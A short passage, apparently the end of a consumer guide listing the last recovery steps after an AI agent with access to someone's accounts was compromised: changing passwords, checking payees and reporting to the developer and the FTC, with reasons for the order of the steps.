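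5. Change the passwords of any other accounts the agent could reach, starting with the bank, and end their open sessions.
6. Check for new payees, scheduled payments and changed contact details, including the accounts that receive a salary or tax refund.
7. Report the incident to the agent's developer and, in the US, report any scam to the Federal Trade Commission.

The call to the bank comes before the password changes because the bank may be able to stop a payment only while it is pending. In the US, quick reporting can also limit the customer's share of an unauthorised loss. The email password comes before the others because an attacker who still controls the mailbox could reset them again.
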